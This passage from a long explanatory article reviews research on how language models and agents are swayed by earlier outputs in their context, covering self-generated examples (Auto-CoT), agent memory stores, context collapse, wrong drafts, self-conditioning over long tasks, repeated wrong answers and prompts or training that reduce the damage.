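These models date from 2023, and later results suggest that what a passage contains matters more than who wrote it. Ross, Koopman and colleagues (2026), in *On the impact of retrieved content representations in RAG Pipelines*, had models answer from retrieved documents that had been rewritten or shortened by various methods, some of which used a language model. Among methods that kept a similar amount of the original content, whether a method used a language model did not predict accuracy. Unlike the earlier test, this one compared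 versions of the same document that did not contradict each other. But Ross and colleagues also cite a 2025 comparison of generated and retrieved passages in which the accuracy of the content, not its origin, determined the answers.

Another part of the original finding is in doubt. In the 2024 experiments, models usually favoured their own text even over other models' text. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026), which examines separate experiments on models' preference for machine-written text, reports no detectable extra preference for a model's own text.

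Newer models still have difficulty with contradictory passages, whoever wrote them. *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that seven models resolved such conflicts poorly and consistently favoured the evidence that came first. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) found that 13 open-weight models preferred claims from governments and newspapers to claims from individuals and social media, but that repeating the less credible claim was enough to reverse the preference. A system that puts five background passages by the same model ahead of one retrieved document may therefore give the model's mistakes a high feedback weight, through both position and repetition, although neither paper tested exactly that arrangement.

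### Writing similar problems first

For problems that need reasoning more than facts, a model can write worked examples instead of background. In analogical prompting, a method from 2023, the user gives the model a problem and asks it to recall a few related ones. The model writes those problems with their solutions and then solves the original, all in one reply. Nobody has to prepare examples for each kind of task, and the model can choose examples that suit the problem.

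*Not the Example, but the Process* (2026) argues that the model benefits from the act of writing the examples, rather than from learning from them as it would from examples in a textbook. If this is right, saving good examples for reuse loses much of their value, and the model has to write new ones every time.

Saved examples written by a model can still be useful when people have too little time to write their own. In *Evaluation of Clinical Trials Reporting Quality using Large Language Models* (2025), models judged how well medical papers had reported their trials. With one example in the prompt, a machine-written explanation led to lower accuracy than a human-written one, but five examples with machine-written explanations gave the best results of all.

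### Auto-CoT and errors that similar examples share

*Automatic Chain of Thought Prompting in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) is the most detailed study of what can go wrong with saved examples. Models from the GPT-3 period solved problems much better after reading a few examples with step-by-step reasoning, known as a chain of thought. People usually wrote these examples by hand, but the study aimed to have the model write them without anyone checking the solutions.

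Much like a search engine, their first attempt retrieved the eight questions in the same test set that were most similar to each test question. GPT-3 solved these after the prompt "Let's think step by step", and the researchers put all eight solutions, right or wrong, before the test question. For comparison, they tried eight questions picked at random. The results on MultiArith, a set of 600 school arithmetic problems, were as follows.

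| Examples in the prompt | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 78.7 |
| Eight similar questions, solved by the model | 82.8 |
| Eight random questions, solved by the model | 86.2 |
| Examples written by hand | 91.7 |

Similar examples did worse than random ones. But on two other datasets, where the system could use solutions written by people, similar examples did better, scoring 48.0 per cent against 47.6 on one and 39.7 against 36.2 on the other. So similarity seems to help when the solutions are right and to hurt when the model has written them itself.

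One test question shows why. It asks how long a chef will need to cook the rest of 15 potatoes if eight are already cooked and each takes nine minutes. The most similar questions were also about chefs and potatoes, and in every one of those examples GPT-3 had mistakenly calculated the time for all the potatoes instead of the remaining ones. After reading them, it answered 135 minutes, when the right answer is 63. With random examples it answered correctly, even though one of them was also wrong. In that example, GPT-3 had calculated a restaurant bill by adding the number of children to the price of the meals, a mistake with no obvious counterpart in a question about potatoes.

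This closely resembles the query drift in the copper example, with the potato mistake in place of the word "Chile". Picking the nearest questions makes shared errors more likely, just as picking the top-ranked documents does.

Similar examples did worse overall than random ones because they left far more of GPT-3's original mistakes uncorrected. In the published figures, GPT-3 answered 128 of the 600 questions wrongly without examples. It still got 60 of these (46.9 per cent) wrong with similar examples, compared with 33 (25.8 per cent) with random ones. Similar examples were no worse at preserving right answers. The overall accuracies imply that they spoiled about 43 of the 472 answers that had been right, while random examples spoiled about 50.

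Mistakes also tended to be concentrated in certain kinds of question. When Zhang, Zhang and colleagues sorted the 600 questions into eight clusters by similarity, GPT-3 got 52.3 per cent of the questions in one cluster wrong, compared with 21.3 per cent overall. Most of the examples chosen for a test question from that cluster would come from the same cluster.

Their remedy, Auto-CoT, takes one example from each cluster:

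1. Turn every question into an embedding and group the embeddings into as many clusters as there will be examples, usually eight.
2. In each cluster, start with the question nearest the centre and have the model solve it step by step.
3. Keep the solution if the question is at most 60 tokens long and the reasoning has at most five steps. Otherwise, try the next nearest question.
4. Put the resulting examples in front of every test question.

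Nobody checks the answers, but they are more likely to be right when the question and solution are short. And if the model's mistakes all fell in one cluster, at most one of the eight examples could be wrong. The paper concludes that all eight would then be right more than 87.5 per cent of the time, but that doesn't follow. If that cluster had an error rate of 52.3 per cent and the system picked a question from it at random, all eight would be right less than half the time. The method limits the number of examples that can share a mistake.

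Auto-CoT, which has the model write its own worked examples, equalled or beat hand-written examples on all ten datasets tested. Its average accuracy was 71.7 per cent, compared with 70.6 for hand-written examples and 63.8 for step-by-step reasoning without examples. On MultiArith, accuracy did not fall significantly even when half the examples were wrong. Wrong examples reduced accuracy more when they all came from the same cluster of similar questions as the test question.

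Using labelled data can improve results further. *Automatic Prompt Augmentation and Selection with Chain-of-Thought from Labeled Data* (2023) found that choosing examples by clustering generally beat hand-written examples but trailed a method that used labelled data by 2.6 per cent. These gains are now historical, since current models reason step by step without examples and solve school arithmetic problems easily. Shared errors remain a problem, however, because systems now save their own work on a much larger scale.

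### Agents that imitate their past runs

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues also tried a version for questions that arrive in batches of 30. The model answered the first batch without examples, then drew its examples for each new batch from its own earlier answers. From the second batch on, it did about as well as with hand-written examples.

Many agents now work this way. An agent is a model that carries out a task through a series of actions, such as clicking on web pages or running commands. After each task, it can store a record of the run in a database called its memory. When a new task arrives, it retrieves and reads the records of similar tasks before starting. These records are a feedback set, although they come from other tasks rather than a first attempt at this one.

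Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, found that the more a new task resembled one retrieved from these records, the more the agent's output resembled the stored output. Because stored runs influence later ones in this way, the researchers compared four rules for deciding which runs to store. They tested the rules on three agents, all running on GPT-4o-mini. EHRAgent writes code to answer questions about medical records, AgentDriver plans the path of a car, and CIC-IoT Agent identifies attacks on networks of devices. The table gives the percentage of tasks each agent completed successfully under each rule.

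| What enters the memory | EHRAgent | AgentDriver | CIC-IoT Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new, only 100 to 180 initial records | 16.9 | 40.5 | 60.3 |
| Every run | 13.0 | 32.5 | 60.0 |
| Runs that a language model judged to be good | 31.4 | 37.0 | 60.7 |
| Runs that passed a comparison with the known answer | 38.9 | 50.9 | 63.3 |

Storing every run was worse than storing none, and all three agents did best when runs had to pass a strict check before being stored. The check stands in for a person who reviews each run, so it relies on knowledge that an agent working alone wouldn't have.

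Using a language model as the judge had mixed results. It nearly doubled EHRAgent's score, which is surprising because well over half of the runs it added to the memory must have been wrong. It added about 1,780 runs, but only about 750 of the agent's answers were right. With AgentDriver, the judge added about 980 runs, at least a quarter of them failures, and the agent did worse than with no new memories. One possible reason for the difference is that EHRAgent reads four past runs for each task, while AgentDriver reads only one and so, as with a single draft, has no others to offset a mistake.

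To test whether bad records were the cause, the researchers ran AgentDriver again with the same retrieved tasks but replaced each stored path with the correct one. The agent immediately did better. When the agent stored every run, or every run the judge approved, the gap between using its own records and using corrected ones kept growing, because each copied mistake went back into the memory for later tasks to copy. Under the strict rule the gap closed, and after about 2,000 tasks the agent with its own records was slightly ahead.

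A system can also delete records that turn out to be unhelpful. Xiong and colleagues removed a record once the agent had used it several times with poor average results. When they used the strict check to judge those results, deletion raised EHRAgent's score from 38.9 to 42.7 per cent and CIC-IoT Agent's from 63.3 to 67.7. When they used the language model instead, CIC-IoT Agent's score fell from 60.7 to 53.1. A weak judge is doubly harmful here because it stores bad records and also deletes good ones.

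### Storing only successes

An agent can sometimes learn from its environment whether it succeeded. In *Self-Generated In-Context Examples Improve LLM Agents for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, Sarukkai, Xie and Fatahalian (2025) stored only the runs that completed their task. The memory began with a few human examples and grew as the agent, again GPT-4o-mini, worked through a set of training tasks. Success on new tasks rose from 73 to 89 per cent on ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, from 75 to 79 per cent on database queries, and from 55 to 64 per cent on a game about combining elements. GPT-4o, a larger model, scored about the same on ALFWorld (88 per cent) using only the human examples.

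A reliable test of success does not guarantee a good memory. When the researchers repeated the whole procedure five times, some memories were noticeably better than others, because a run that the agent stored early shaped many of the later ones. Some successful runs also contained bad decisions that had not caused those runs to fail, but the agent could fail at other tasks by copying them.

Sarukkai and colleagues therefore scored each stored run by what happened when the agent used it:

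value of a run = Σ oᵢ · fᵢ / Σ fᵢ

Here oᵢ is 1 if task i succeeded and 0 if it failed, and fᵢ is how often the agent retrieved the run during that task. A run that the agent retrieved three times in a successful task and once in a failed one has a value of 0.75. Keeping only the most valuable run for each training task raised the score on the element game from 64 to 72 per cent, and the other two scores by one or two points. This method required building five memories in parallel, which took five times as many model calls during training.

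### Storing lessons from successes and failures

An agent can also learn from a failed run, but if it imitates whatever it reads, it can hardly use the raw record. *ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025), designed for agents that browse the web or fix software, has the model turn each run into at most three short lessons. These might be strategies from a successful run or warnings from a failed one. The model itself judges, without access to the right answer, whether the run succeeded.

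On WebArena, a set of 684 web tasks, the success rate rose from 40.5 to 48.8 per cent with Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 46.7 to 53.9 with Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 41.7 to 46.3 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On a set of 500 real software bugs, it rose from 34.2 to 38.8 per cent with Flash and from 54.0 to 57.4 with Pro. On WebArena's 187 shopping tasks, Flash judged its own runs correctly only 72.7 per cent of the time, so more than a quarter of the lessons may have come from mislabelled runs. In a simulation, raising the judge's accuracy from 70 to 90 per cent made little difference, although perfect labels gave the best result.

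That fits poorly with the damage a weak judge did to AgentDriver. The difference may come from the form of the memories. A general lesson such as "check the full order history, not only the recent orders" can be sound even if the run it came from failed, while a stored driving path from a failed run is wrong in every detail the agent copies. Adding failed runs raised ReasoningBank's score by three points but lowered the score of another system, which stores routines instead of lessons, from 44.4 to 42.2 per cent.

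Lessons from several past runs helped no more than lessons from one. The success rate on the shopping tasks was 39.0 per cent without memory, 49.7 with lessons from one past run, and 46.0, 45.5 and 44.4 with lessons from two, three and four. The difference between one and four is ten tasks, so the exact order could be chance. But the results show no sign of the benefit that a search gets from averaging over many documents. A second or third lesson probably comes from a less similar task, and a lesson about something else can't correct a mistake in the first.

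### Context collapse

Memories also have to stay a manageable size. One solution is to keep a single set of notes and have the model rewrite all of it after each task. *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports that this can lead to "context collapse", in which the model shortens its notes so much that its accuracy drops. An agent working through AppWorld, a set of tasks with simulated apps such as email, had 18,282 tokens of notes at step 60 and an accuracy of 66.7 per cent. At the next step the model cut the notes to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1 per cent, below the 63.7 per cent the agent scored with no notes.

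The ACE system updates its notes with short, separate entries instead of rewriting them in full. One copy of the model attempts the task, a second looks for lessons in the attempt, and a third turns these into entries. Ordinary code then adds the entries to the notes, removes duplicates and counts how often each entry helped or harmed. On AppWorld's standard tasks, an average of two success measures rose from 53.3 to 70.3 per cent with separate entries, but only to 56.9 per cent when the model rewrote the notes in full.

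How well this works depends on what the agent can learn about its results. AppWorld runs the agent's code, so the agent can see errors without being given the right answers. Across all of AppWorld, ACE raised the average score from 42.4 to 57.2 per cent without the answers and to 59.4 with them. The agent gets less feedback when it answers questions about financial reports. The next table shows average accuracy on two sets of these questions. Dynamic Cheatsheet is the system whose notes collapsed, and "during the test" means that the agent updated its notes as it answered the test questions.

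| Notes | Right answers available | DeepSeek-V3.1 | GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 69.1 | 73.3 |
| ACE, from training questions | Yes | 81.9 | 82.8 |
| ACE, from training questions | No | 77.1 | 77.4 |
| ACE, during the test | No | 72.9 | 77.1 |
| Dynamic Cheatsheet, during the test | No | 65.4 | 69.5 |

GPT-5.1, the newest model in these memory experiments, still loses almost four points when it keeps unchecked notes in Dynamic Cheatsheet. ACE raises scores on average without the right answers, but not in every case. On labelling figures in company reports, DeepSeek's score fell from 70.7 to 67.3 per cent when it updated its notes during the test, while GPT-5.1's rose from 73.5 to 75.2.

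Occasional bad lessons did limited harm. In one test on the same labelling task, the researchers had the right answers but deliberately fed ACE harmful lessons. Accuracy was 76.1 per cent when one update in five was harmful, compared with 78.3 per cent with no harmful updates. Accuracy fell below the level achieved without notes only when every update was harmful, reaching 66.7 per cent.

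## What a wrong earlier answer does to the next one

An agent with a memory reads its old records alongside a new task, so it is hard to tell how much harm any one mistake does. Some researchers have deliberately put a wrong answer in a model's context and compared the model's next answer with a fresh attempt at the same question. Because the question is the same in both cases, its difficulty cannot explain a lower score.

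### One wrong draft on a hard problem

*Contextual Drag* covers 11 models, all of which reason at length before answering. The eight tasks are four sets of competition maths problems, two sets of multiple-choice questions, a test of understanding computer code, and a number puzzle.

For each task, the researchers collected solutions from the three open-weight models that did best on it. They kept only the problems with at least two right and two wrong solutions, and used the wrong ones as drafts. Each tested model then received a problem with one wrong draft and instructions to check the draft step by step, declare it correct or incorrect, and write a correct solution of its own if necessary. Every model answered every problem 16 times.

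On problems from the 2024 AIME, an American maths competition, GPT-OSS-20B scored 51.9 per cent with no draft and 17.5 per cent with one wrong draft. Gemini 3 Pro scored 98.8 per cent in both cases. Only ten AIME problems passed the selection, so the table below averages scores across all four maths sets, which have 60 problems in total. The last two columns show results from prompt variations that the researchers tried only on open-weight models.

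| Model | No draft | One wrong draft | Wrong draft, no instruction to check it | Wrong draft, labelled as wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96.1 | 92.8 | – | – |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 95.8 | 94.0 | – | – |
| GPT-5 | 86.0 | 83.1 | – | – |
| Nemotron-32B | 76.1 | 61.6 | 61.9 | 70.7 |
| Nemotron-7B | 61.9 | 48.9 | 47.4 | 55.0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 60.7 | 46.8 | 53.0 | 31.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 52.1 | 36.2 | 37.1 | 44.1 |
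| GPT-OSS-20B | 50.7 | 17.5 | 40.1 | 18.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 41.4 | 26.8 | 27.7 | 33.5 |

The three proprietary models lost two or three points, and the open-weight models lost between 13 and 33. The table leaves out two small models that solved few of the problems even without a draft. Greater size did little to reduce the loss among the open-weight models, since Nemotron-32B lost slightly more than Nemotron-7B.

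The researchers chose problems that were hard for open-weight models, and the Gemini models solved nearly all of them unaided, so the results don't show that the strongest models can ignore a bad draft. A wrong draft might still mislead Gemini on a problem it finds hard. GPT-5 solved fewer of the problems unaided, and its results with a wrong draft are mixed. On the set it found hardest, it scored 76.6 per cent without a draft and 77.7 with a wrong one, but it lost about six points on two of the other sets.

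GPT-OSS-20B's collapse is also a poor guide to what a wrong draft usually does. When it wasn't told to check the draft, it averaged 40.1 instead of 17.5, so about two thirds of its loss came from the checking instruction, though it isn't clear why. For the Nemotron and Qwen models, the instruction made little difference in maths, and it helped Qwen3-32B on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Qwen3-32B scored 57.6 per cent there with no draft, 34.2 when told to check a wrong draft and 22.7 when given one without that instruction.

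The models also did not always read their own drafts. GPT-OSS-20B was not among the top three on any task, so every draft it read in this test came from another model, usually a stronger one. GPT-5 and Gemini also read only other models' drafts, but in maths those came from weaker models. A model may be more likely to accept a stronger model's mistake than its own, and more likely to catch a weaker model's.

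In a separate test, GPT-OSS-20B did revise its own work, answering a question, reading its answer and answering again for several rounds. Averaged over 16 runs, its accuracy gradually declined, while a majority vote among independent answers grew steadily more accurate as more answers were added. The decline is roughly what one would expect from the model's keep rate and repair rate on the AIME problems, where it scored 73.1 per cent with a right draft and 17.5 per cent with a wrong one. Starting from 52 per cent accuracy, those rates give 46 per cent after one round of revision and a long-run limit of 39 per cent. But GPT-OSS-20B was one of the models that wrong drafts harmed most, so the others might not decline in the same way.

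### Following the draft's route

A wrong draft could lower accuracy simply by distracting the model. To test whether the new answers resembled the drafts, the researchers used the Game of 24, in which the player makes 24 from four numbers, using each once. Any answer can be drawn as a tree, with the numbers at the tips of the branches and an operation at each fork. The distance between two answers is the fewest changes needed to turn one tree into the other, where each change inserts, deletes or relabels one point.

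Suppose the numbers are 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the wrong draft is (1 + 2) × 3 × 4 = 36. Changing the plus sign to a multiplication sign gives a right answer, 1 × 2 × 3 × 4 = 24, at a distance of one from the draft. Another right answer, (3 + 1) × (4 + 2), is further away because its expression tree has a different shape.

After reading a wrong draft, the models gave answers that were significantly closer to it than their answers without a draft. This gap remained when the researchers removed the prompt's invitation to reuse sound ideas, so the invitation alone doesn't explain the resemblance. The result was similar when they showed the models two wrong drafts and measured the distance to the nearer one.

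A small distance isn't a mistake in itself, as the example shows, but accuracy also fell. Qwen3-32B solved 78.5 per cent of the puzzles with no draft, 43.4 per cent with one wrong draft and 25.5 per cent with two. The drop is surprising because checking an answer in this game takes only three small calculations.

Extra attempts helped less than usual when the context contained a wrong draft, as expected if the draft keeps leading the model to the same approach. On the AIME problems, GPT-OSS-20B had an 83 per cent chance of getting at least one right answer in five attempts without a draft, and a 40 per cent chance with a wrong one.

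### Knowing that the draft is wrong

To test whether the models had simply failed to notice that the drafts were wrong, the researchers wrote a prompt that repeatedly called the draft incorrect and told the model not to copy its answer. In maths, this recovered roughly half of the loss, or somewhat more, for the Nemotron and Qwen models (last column of the table). It barely helped GPT-OSS-20B, and GPT-OSS-120B did much worse than when it had to judge the draft for itself.

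The exception was MMLU-Redux, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Five of the six models did better with a draft labelled as wrong than with no draft, and Nemotron-32B rose from 67.2 to 80.3 per cent. One likely reason is that the label rules out an option, which raises the chance of guessing correctly among four options from a quarter to a third. But GPQA also has four options, and all six models scored lower there with the labelled draft than with no draft, three of them by less than three points.

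Even when a model correctly declared the draft wrong, its final answers were often less accurate than they were without a draft. On the AIME 2024 problems, GPT-OSS-20B was right in only 28.5 per cent of these runs, compared with 51.9 per cent without a draft. Nemotron-7B did better with the draft, at 76.0 per cent compared with 67.5. On GPQA, five of the six models scored below their no-draft results in these runs.

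This selection favours high scores, because a model is more likely to spot an error in a problem it can solve. Nemotron's gain therefore doesn't prove that the wrong draft helped. GPT-OSS-20B's loss is stronger evidence of harm, because it appears despite the selection. That model could reject a draft and still fail on problems it would often have solved without seeing the draft.

### Many small mistakes in a long task

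In a long task, the context is more likely to contain dozens of small earlier results, a few of them wrong, than a full draft solution. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) studied this case in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, using a task so simple that all but the smallest models almost always got the first step right.

The prompt contains a list of 100 five-letter words, each with a whole number between −99 and 99. In each turn, the user names a word and the model adds its number to a running total. If "alarm" is worth 88 and "coach" is worth −31, the total is 88 after the first word and 57 after the second. The task requires no outside knowledge or planning.

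Qwen3-32B, answering without reasoning first, had a less than 50 per cent chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake. If a model has a constant probability p of being right in each turn, its chance of completing t turns without a mistake is pᵗ. At 99 per cent accuracy per turn, that chance stays above 50 per cent for 68 turns. The models did worse than this because their accuracy per turn fell as the task went on.

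A model's accuracy could fall over many turns because the context gets longer or because it contains more and more of the model's own mistakes. To separate these explanations, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier replies with prepared ones in which a chosen proportion of the totals were wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100. They counted a turn as correct if the model updated its previous total correctly, even if that total was wrong. Histories with different error rates contain the same number of turns, so any difference in accuracy between them comes from the errors. When the history has no errors, any fall in accuracy since the first turn comes from length.

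Both explanations were right. Larger models were more accurate over long histories, and those with over 200 billion parameters, such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, were almost perfectly accurate at turn 100 when the history contained no errors. But their accuracy still fell as the proportion of wrong totals in the history rose. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. They suggest it happens because language models learn to produce the most likely continuation of a text, and that continuation is another mistake when the history is full of mistakes.

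Self-conditioning disappeared when the researchers turned on the thinking mode of the Qwen3 models, which had learned through reinforcement learning to reason before each reply. Accuracy at turn 100 was then stable even if every earlier total was wrong. Asking Gemma 3, an ordinary model, to reason step by step did not have the same effect. The Qwen3 models were the only thinking models in the error-rate test. The paper tested GPT-5 and Claude only on how many additions they could do in a single turn, so the result doesn't cover them.

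Gemma 3 improved at first when told to recheck its earlier totals, but the checks soon filled its context and its accuracy dropped sharply. The Qwen3 thinking models hardly improved with the same instruction, and sometimes made arithmetic mistakes during the check.

Something similar may happen to agents on realistic tasks. Sinha and colleagues read other researchers' notes on failed runs and looked for cases where an early mistake had led to repeated ones. They estimate that these made up about 20 per cent of failures on GAIA (a test for general assistants), 33 per cent on an online shopping task and 48 per cent on the household game ALFWorld. These figures depend on the researchers' judgement, and an agent can also repeat a mistake because it can't find another approach.

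### Why thinking protected models in one test and not the other

Qwen3 models in thinking mode were unaffected by a hundred wrong totals in the running-sum task, but scored about 15 points lower in maths after reading a single wrong draft. Both experiments used the same family of models, so the tasks must explain the difference.

A running total depends only on the numbers the user has given, which remain in the context. A model can therefore ignore its earlier replies and add up the numbers again. Qwen3 may have done this, because its reasoning did not refer to earlier totals. In *Contextual Drag*, the prompt presents the draft as something to check and perhaps reuse. This may have hurt GPT-OSS-20B, which did much better when it didn't have to check the draft. But removing the checking instruction hardly improved the Qwen models' maths results, so it cannot be the main reason for their losses.

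Unlike a wrong total, which is only a number, a wrong draft contains a plausible argument, often with several correct steps before the mistake. After following part of that argument, the model can end up committed to the same approach.

Difficulty could also explain the difference. A model that does each addition almost perfectly can compare the wrong answer with a reliable one of its own. On a competition problem that Qwen3-32B solves about half the time, its own reasoning is much less reliable, and a confident draft has more influence. No one has yet varied these factors separately, for example by giving models wrong worked solutions to easy sums. For now, the running-sum result is good evidence that thinking protects a model from wrong intermediate results it can easily recalculate, but it isn't evidence about drafts of hard problems.

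### The same wrong answer several times over

Chat users often get a wrong answer, fail to notice, and ask again or suggest a wrong answer themselves. *Pigeonholing* (Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models in two such situations. In the first, the conversation shows the model answering a question wrongly, once or several times, before the user asks it again. In the second, the user asks a question and suggests a wrong answer. Nobody tells the model that the answer is wrong.

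Three of the models were proprietary. The table gives their accuracy, in per cent, on 43 problems about geometric shapes.

| Model | No answer shown | After two wrong replies | After a wrong suggestion from the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 45.6 | 16.6 | 17.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.9 | 38.1 | 41.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 84.6 | 79.3 | 68.6 |

The paper reports these results as drops of 37 and 39 per cent, both relative to the models' original accuracy. In percentage points, the average drops were 20 and 22. The 37 per cent figure is the average after two wrong replies, when GPT-4.1 lost 64 per cent of its original accuracy, Gemini 41 per cent and Sonnet 6 per cent. The paper's headline range of 38 to 40 per cent also draws on coding tests, where accuracy fell by an average of 36 per cent after five wrong replies and 45 per cent after a wrong suggestion. Each model was tested on 50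 coding problems that it had failed at the first attempt, so those figures give little evidence about programs it would normally get right.

The models also differed more than an average shows. Sonnet 4.6, the newest model in these experiments, lost only five points after wrong replies attributed to it and 16 after a wrong suggestion from the user. The test may explain part of this resistance. The researchers usually inserted the model's most common wrong answer, but if it had solved a problem in every attempt, they inserted a random number instead. This must have happened most often with the strongest model, and a random number is probably easier to reject. Newer models may also be more robust, in which case the losses of GPT-4.1 and the small open-weight models are already out of date.

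Nam and colleagues conclude that a model's initial competence on a problem does little to protect it from a wrong earlier answer. That fits GPT-4.1, whose accuracy with the wrong answer correlated only weakly with its accuracy without it (0.13 and 0.22 in the two versions). But the correlations were about 0.7 for Gemini, and 0.52 and 0.74 for Sonnet, so these two models were more likely to withstand a wrong answer on problems they could already solve.

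Repeating the wrong answer lowered accuracy further. The researchers tested three small open-weight models on six sets of multiple-choice questions. Gemma-2-2B's average accuracy fell from 41 per cent to 24 after one wrong reply and to 16 after five. Qwen3-4B's fell from 65 to 59 after one and to 49 after five. Repeating a wrong answer in a conversation seems to give it more weight as feedback, much as repeating text in a search query does.

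The models were also copying, not just getting confused. A question with four options has three wrong ones, so about a third of a model's wrong answers should match the inserted one by chance. After ten repetitions on GPQA questions, between 75 and 99 per cent of the wrong answers from each of seven open-weight models matched it. The researchers had chosen the inserted option at random from the wrong ones, so it often wasn't a mistake the model would have made by itself.

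On controversial questions, an earlier reply attributed to the model influenced its answers more, on average, than the user's opinion did. The three proprietary models took a yes-or-no stance on 56 claims, such as whether employers should be allowed to monitor their staff. Without either influence, they departed from their usual stance less than 5 per cent of the time. They switched in 18 per cent of answers when the user favoured the opposite stance, and in 28 per cent when the earlier reply had taken it.

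### Less variety, even after a right answer

Even a correct earlier answer can narrow the next one. Nam and colleagues took five programming problems and wrote an unusual but correct solution to each. One problem asks whether a single swap can put the letters a, b and c in order. The sample solution lists all six arrangements with the answer for each. Sonnet 4.6 never wrote this solution unaided, but after seeing it five times as its own earlier reply, the model used it in all 50 attempts.

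Sonnet's 50 attempts at each of the five problems originally contained between 3 and 45 different programs. After the five repeated replies, three of the problems had only one program each. GPT-4.1 lost much less variety on most problems, and Gemini 2.5 Pro still wrote at least 38 different programs for each. Two programs count as different if a single character differs, so these counts can exaggerate how varied the original approaches were.

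Some models' answers to open-ended questions also became less varied. Gemini wrote an average of 49.4 different replies out of 50 to questions from PRISM, a collection of real users' prompts. After it had seen one of its own replies twice, the average fell to 33.8, and after five times to 7.9. Sonnet's average fell from 42.4 to 17.8 after five times, while GPT-4.1's hardly changed. Gemini's replies also became much more alike on a measure of similarity in meaning.

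Repeating an earlier answer may be harmless or even useful for a factual question, since a model that has answered correctly should give the same answer again. It is a problem when someone asks again to get a different idea. Relevant documents about Chilean mines similarly narrowed the copper search.

### Correcting someone else's mistake

If models repeat mistakes because the mistakes appear in their own replies, it might help to present the same text as someone else's. Tsui (2025) tested this in *Self-Correction Bench* by placing identical errors either in the model's reply, as if the model had just written them and could continue, or in the user's message, which the model answered in a new reply. In Tsui's example, the model ended its reply without a correction when the claim that 1 + 1 is 3 appeared as its own, but politely gave the right answer when the user made the claim.

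Tsui measures the difference with the blind spot:

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy after its own error / accuracy after the user's error)

A model's blind spot is the relative drop in how often it reaches the right answer when the earlier error is its own rather than the user's. A model that gets there 60 per cent of the time after the user's error and 15 per cent after its own has a blind spot of 75 per cent. The errors tested ranged from slips in trivial questions to real mistakes in long maths solutions. The average blind spot over 14 open-weight models that don't reason before answering was 64.5 per cent, and Claude Sonnet 4's was 41.4 per cent. For reasoning models it was small and sometimes negative; a negative value means the model corrected its own errors more often than the user's.

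Nam and colleagues found that Sonnet 4.6 lost more accuracy after the user's mistake than after its own, which seems to contradict Tsui's result. But the two experiments put the model's own mistake in different places. In Tsui's test, the model is still writing the reply that contains the error. In Nam and colleagues' experiment, that reply is over and the user has asked the question again, so the model starts a new reply whether the mistake was its own or the user's. The blind spot may therefore depend more on whether the model starts a new reply than on whose error it is. Tsui acknowledges that the test's design cannot separate these two factors.

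Relabeling a bad draft is not enough to make it harmless. The drafts in *Contextual Drag* did harm even though they were in the user's message and the prompt did not attribute them to the model.

The blind spot figure of 64.5 per cent also overstates what an engineer could gain by presenting a model's output as someone else's, because it comes from errors that Tsui inserted. When Tsui collected errors that models had made and left uncorrected, and presented them as the user's, the models caught only 4.3 to 10.8 per cent. The models probably didn't know how to fix many of the rest.

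### Prompts and training that reduce the damage

In models that don't reason before answering, Tsui reduced the average blind spot by 89.3 per cent by adding "Wait" after the inserted error and letting the model continue. With its thinking mode off, Qwen3-32B reached the right answer 4.5 per cent of the time after its own error, and 79.3 per cent of the time when "Wait" was added. With thinking on, the figure was 89.4 per cent without "Wait".

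Tsui traces the blind spot to training data. In several large collections of conversations used to train ordinary chat models, the typical reply contains no words that signal a correction, such as "wait" or "hold on". In two collections of reasoning written by thinking models, the typical example contains 30 and 170 such words respectively. Training Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 examples of such reasoning reduced its blind spot by 76 per cent on average. The model evidently learned a general habit of rechecking, because it became better at correcting errors in maths even though almost none of the examples were about maths.

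The models in *Contextual Drag* already had a habit of rechecking, and it was not enough to protect them from wrong drafts. The paper tests two ways of cleaning up the draft first. In the first, the model rewrites the draft and then solves the problem with the new version in its context. In the second, the model plans how to solve the problem before it sees the draft, copies out only the correct steps that fit the plan, and solves the problem with those.

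Rewriting the draft and selecting steps from it both generally help, but selecting steps is more reliable. On GPQA, Qwen3-32B scored 22.7 per cent with an uncleaned draft, 27.0 after rewriting it and 58.4 after selecting steps, slightly above its 57.6 with no draft. Having a plan first may stop the draft from setting the direction. But on the code test, the same model scored 13 points lower after selecting steps than with no draft, and GPT-OSS-20B did better in maths by rewriting the draft than by selecting steps.

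These methods at least double the computation needed for an answer. All the drafts in the test were wrong, so deleting them would have restored the no-draft score without the extra computation. Cleaning a draft makes sense only if it keeps the benefit of correct drafts, which this test did not measure.

The researchers did measure that benefit when they trained GPT-OSS-20B. Half of its 80,000 training examples contained a correct draft, and the model learned to confirm it and reuse its answer. The other half contained a wrong draft, and the model learned to reject it and solve the problem from scratch. The next table shows percentage accuracy before and after training. HMMT is the Harvard–MIT maths tournament.

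| Problems | Wrong draft, before | Wrong draft, after | Right draft, before | Right draft, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 17.5 | 40.6 | 73.1 | 50.6 |
| AIME 2025 | 18.8 | 20.7 | 73.6 | 49.0 |
| HMMT 2024 | 13.3 | 19.2 | 70.3 | 44.9 |
| HMMT 2025 | 21.2 | 27.8 | 76.8 | 49.1 |

The trained model does better with wrong drafts but scores 22 to 28 points lower with right ones. With a right draft, it now does about as well as the original model did with no draft at all. On AIME 2024, where the gain was largest, training helps overall if about half or more of the drafts are wrong. On the other three sets, more than four in five must be wrong. A simpler form of reinforcement learning, which rewarded only right final answers, raised accuracy with wrong drafts by two to five points.

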